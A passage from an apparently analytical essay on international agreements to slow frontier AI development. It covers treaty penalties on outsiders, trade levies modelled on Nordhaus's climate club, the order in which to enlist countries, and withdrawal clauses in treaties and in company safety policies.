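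Denying outsiders new chips would be a powerful penalty if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. MIRI thinks it would then be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and that outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. But training methods could improve faster than the chips wear out. If a fifth of an outsider's chips failed each year while training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years it would have about half its chips, but they could do nearly 14 times as much training as all of its chips could at the start (0.8³ × 3³). A ban on chip sales could therefore fail unless members also restricted research, as the draft requires.

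Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement has serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse their new powers to track researchers and computing. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence poses even greater risks, including a far greater risk of authoritarianism. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely than they do could reasonably reject the agreement.

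The penalties also raise a question of legitimacy. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't create duties for a state without its consent. The UN Charter generally prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, could seek that authorisation. But they would also head the treaty's executive council, so other countries might see the arrangement as two powers protecting their lead.

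The most serious objection is that the penalties could start a war. A country that expects an attack on its data centres has a reason to hide them, defend them or finish its project sooner. Threats are also less credible against a country with nuclear weapons. MIRI also recognises that members may leave the treaty and join the race if they doubt that they can stop an outsider.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to a country that pursues a dangerous technology. Yet North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one superintelligence built outside their proposed agreement to that of a large-scale nuclear war, so even a treaty as successful as the NPT would fail by their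 standard.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a milder way to penalise outsiders. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-member countries, regardless of how much carbon went into each product. The tariff would make staying out expensive, and members could stop charging it to a country as soon as that country joined.

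In Nordhaus's simulations, voluntary agreements without penalties achieved very little, but small tariffs could sustain a large club with substantial emissions cuts. The same tariffs attracted fewer countries when the carbon price was high, because joining then cost more than paying the tariff.

The Montreal Protocol combined penalties with rewards. Its members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 they set up a fund to help developing countries comply. China and India joined soon afterwards, and the protocol eventually reached universal membership.

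An AI club could let members trade AI services freely and charge a levy on services from outside. Suppose an outside company earns $4 billion a year from customers in the club, and complying with the club's rules would cost it $1 billion a year. If the company had to absorb the whole levy, a 20% levy would cost it $800 million a year, so it would stay out. A 30% levy would cost it $1.2 billion, so it would be better off joining.

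A border levy might persuade a company to accept audits and safety tests. It is much less likely to persuade one to give up a chance of leading the world in AI, which could be worth far more than its current sales. The levy also gives the club little influence over Chinese developers, because their revenue is small compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and a levy is hard to apply to model weights that anyone can download for free.

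Chinese developers want chips far more than foreign sales. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so threatening to withhold chips adds little pressure. Offering more could be a strong inducement, but it could also shorten the US lead that makes an American slowdown tolerable. One compromise is to provide computing power in monitored data centres abroad, where the owner could limit it to running existing models. China might see this as dependence on a rival, but smaller countries could find it attractive.

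### Whom to sign up first

Governments can negotiate a regime in stages. Amodei proposes three steps. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order.

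A government that starts at home can use its own courts and inspectors. In the middle case calculated earlier, the United States alone could bring 40% of the world's compute under verified coverage. The United States already has a weak foundation for this. Hindustan Times reports that the White House accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and that President Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

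A domestic slowdown would be harder to sustain. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States might be able to pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Audits and safety tests don't carry the same risk, because they can confirm what companies are doing without slowing them much.

Amodei also wants companies to start setting standards while legislators work, because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. A common speed limit could preserve its lead. Karpf's objection is a good reason for public officials to write the limits, but it isn't a reason to delay letting evaluators into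 the companies.

Bringing in other democracies would add only about five percentage points to verified coverage in the middle case, but they matter more for their position in the chip industry. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three main memory makers. An alliance with them could track new chips far more effectively than the United States could alone.

The alliance could, however, make a later agreement with China harder. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place throughout. His similar plan from June 2026 has democracies use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies, which The Decoder describes as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. Beijing has little reason to join a regime whose founders say this openly, unless it expects to fall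 further behind by staying out.

The Toda Peace Institute objects that democracies alone can't govern risks as large as those Amodei describes. It proposes a process in the UN General Assembly to work on verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. Those states have a good claim to be heard, but a forum with nearly 200 members would probably take years to agree on technical rules. It therefore seems better suited to giving a regime legitimacy than to starting one.

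Scher and colleagues would instead build the coalition around the United States and China. They expect nearly all other countries to follow, because most depend on one or both for trade and technology. Even if the two powers failed to enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up, roughly four times as long as the United States could gain by acting alone.

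Neither government appears ready for this. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's answer to the idea of a slowdown: "whoever wins AI wins". The two countries also can't yet verify much about each other's computing. MIRI recommends building up in phases, starting with transparency and better verification methods and ending with binding commitments.

The most promising order combines parts of these plans. The United States could require domestic audits now while registering new chips with its allies and testing inspection methods with China. None of these steps requires anyone to slow down. Limits on the pace of development could take effect only once enough participants, including China, have joined. If the United States instead completes the alliance of democracies before approaching China, it will have more leverage but may have less time, since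 Chinese developers will continue to improve.

### Letting members out if an outsider advances

Countries may refuse to join an agreement that would leave them helpless if an outsider caught up. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a cap on training compute should end and when members should be able to leave early. He assumes that NATO countries and China have signed, but that a few states outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI.

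Finke recommends that the cap last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice in response to extraordinary events.

He bases the notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. If a country far behind obtained enough chips for the largest permitted training run and started to build a data centre, it could finish in about four months, the fastest construction time for a frontier facility so far. A member that gave notice on the first day of construction could exceed the cap when the data centre opened. If the member took a month to discover the project and another to decide to give notice, it would still be bound for two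 months after the opening.

Members might have to give notice long before an outsider looked dangerous. Suppose a 6.5-month lead shrinks by half a month for every month of a halt, as in the earlier catch-up model, and restarting development takes four months. If the leader must also give four months' notice, it needs eight months to respond and loses four months of its lead in that time. It would therefore have to give notice after only five months, while still four months ahead. A nervous government might do so even sooner, to keep its options open.

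#### What earlier treaties did

Finke found that none of the major treaties he surveyed set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement, but most let individual members leave. Under the START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, the United States or the Soviet Union could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The clearest precedent for a country leaving an agreement because of outsiders is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002, and President George W. Bush said that the treaty prevented it from defending against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Russia lost the treaty's protection even though it hadn't caused that threat.

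Leaving out an exit clause might not keep members in. Under strict conditions, international law allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members could be such a change. An explicit clause at least gives everyone a procedure and a notice period.

Finke rates a clause allowing withdrawal for extraordinary events highly for protecting national sovereignty, which makes it easier for countries to join. He rates it poorly for accuracy, because members may leave when the danger from AI hasn't fallen, and for verifiability, because others may be unable to tell whether their reasons are genuine. He would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

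The MIRI draft is much stricter than Finke's proposal. A country that withdraws would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence. Finke wants members to be able to respond to an outsider by resuming development, while MIRI wants them to stop the outsider. MIRI's version is safer if the coalition can stop the outsider. If it can't, careful countries would have given up their chips while a reckless one kept developing AI.

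#### Exit clauses in company policies

Some companies have written similar clauses into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

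The argument for these clauses is that a careful company may achieve little by holding back a model if an equally dangerous one is already available. The clauses also make it easier for the company to adopt a strict policy. But a second dangerous model can still add to the risk, especially if its developer has more customers or weaker security than the first developer.

These clauses also let a company decide for itself whether a rival is reckless, even though it can benefit from concluding so and outsiders may not see the evidence. Once it relaxes its safeguards, its rivals can use that as a reason to relax theirs. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance each year of invoking its clause by mistake or for convenience. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If an independent referee reduced each company's chance to 2%,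 that figure would fall to about 10%.

A safer clause would let members relax the speed limit only after an outside evaluator confirmed a specific event, such as an uncovered developer coming within five points of the leader on a capability index. Members would relax the limit only as far as needed to keep a modest lead, and restore it if that developer joined or fell back. Audits, incident reports and security rules would continue throughout, because they do little to help an outsider catch up and members couldn't verify a new slowdown without them.
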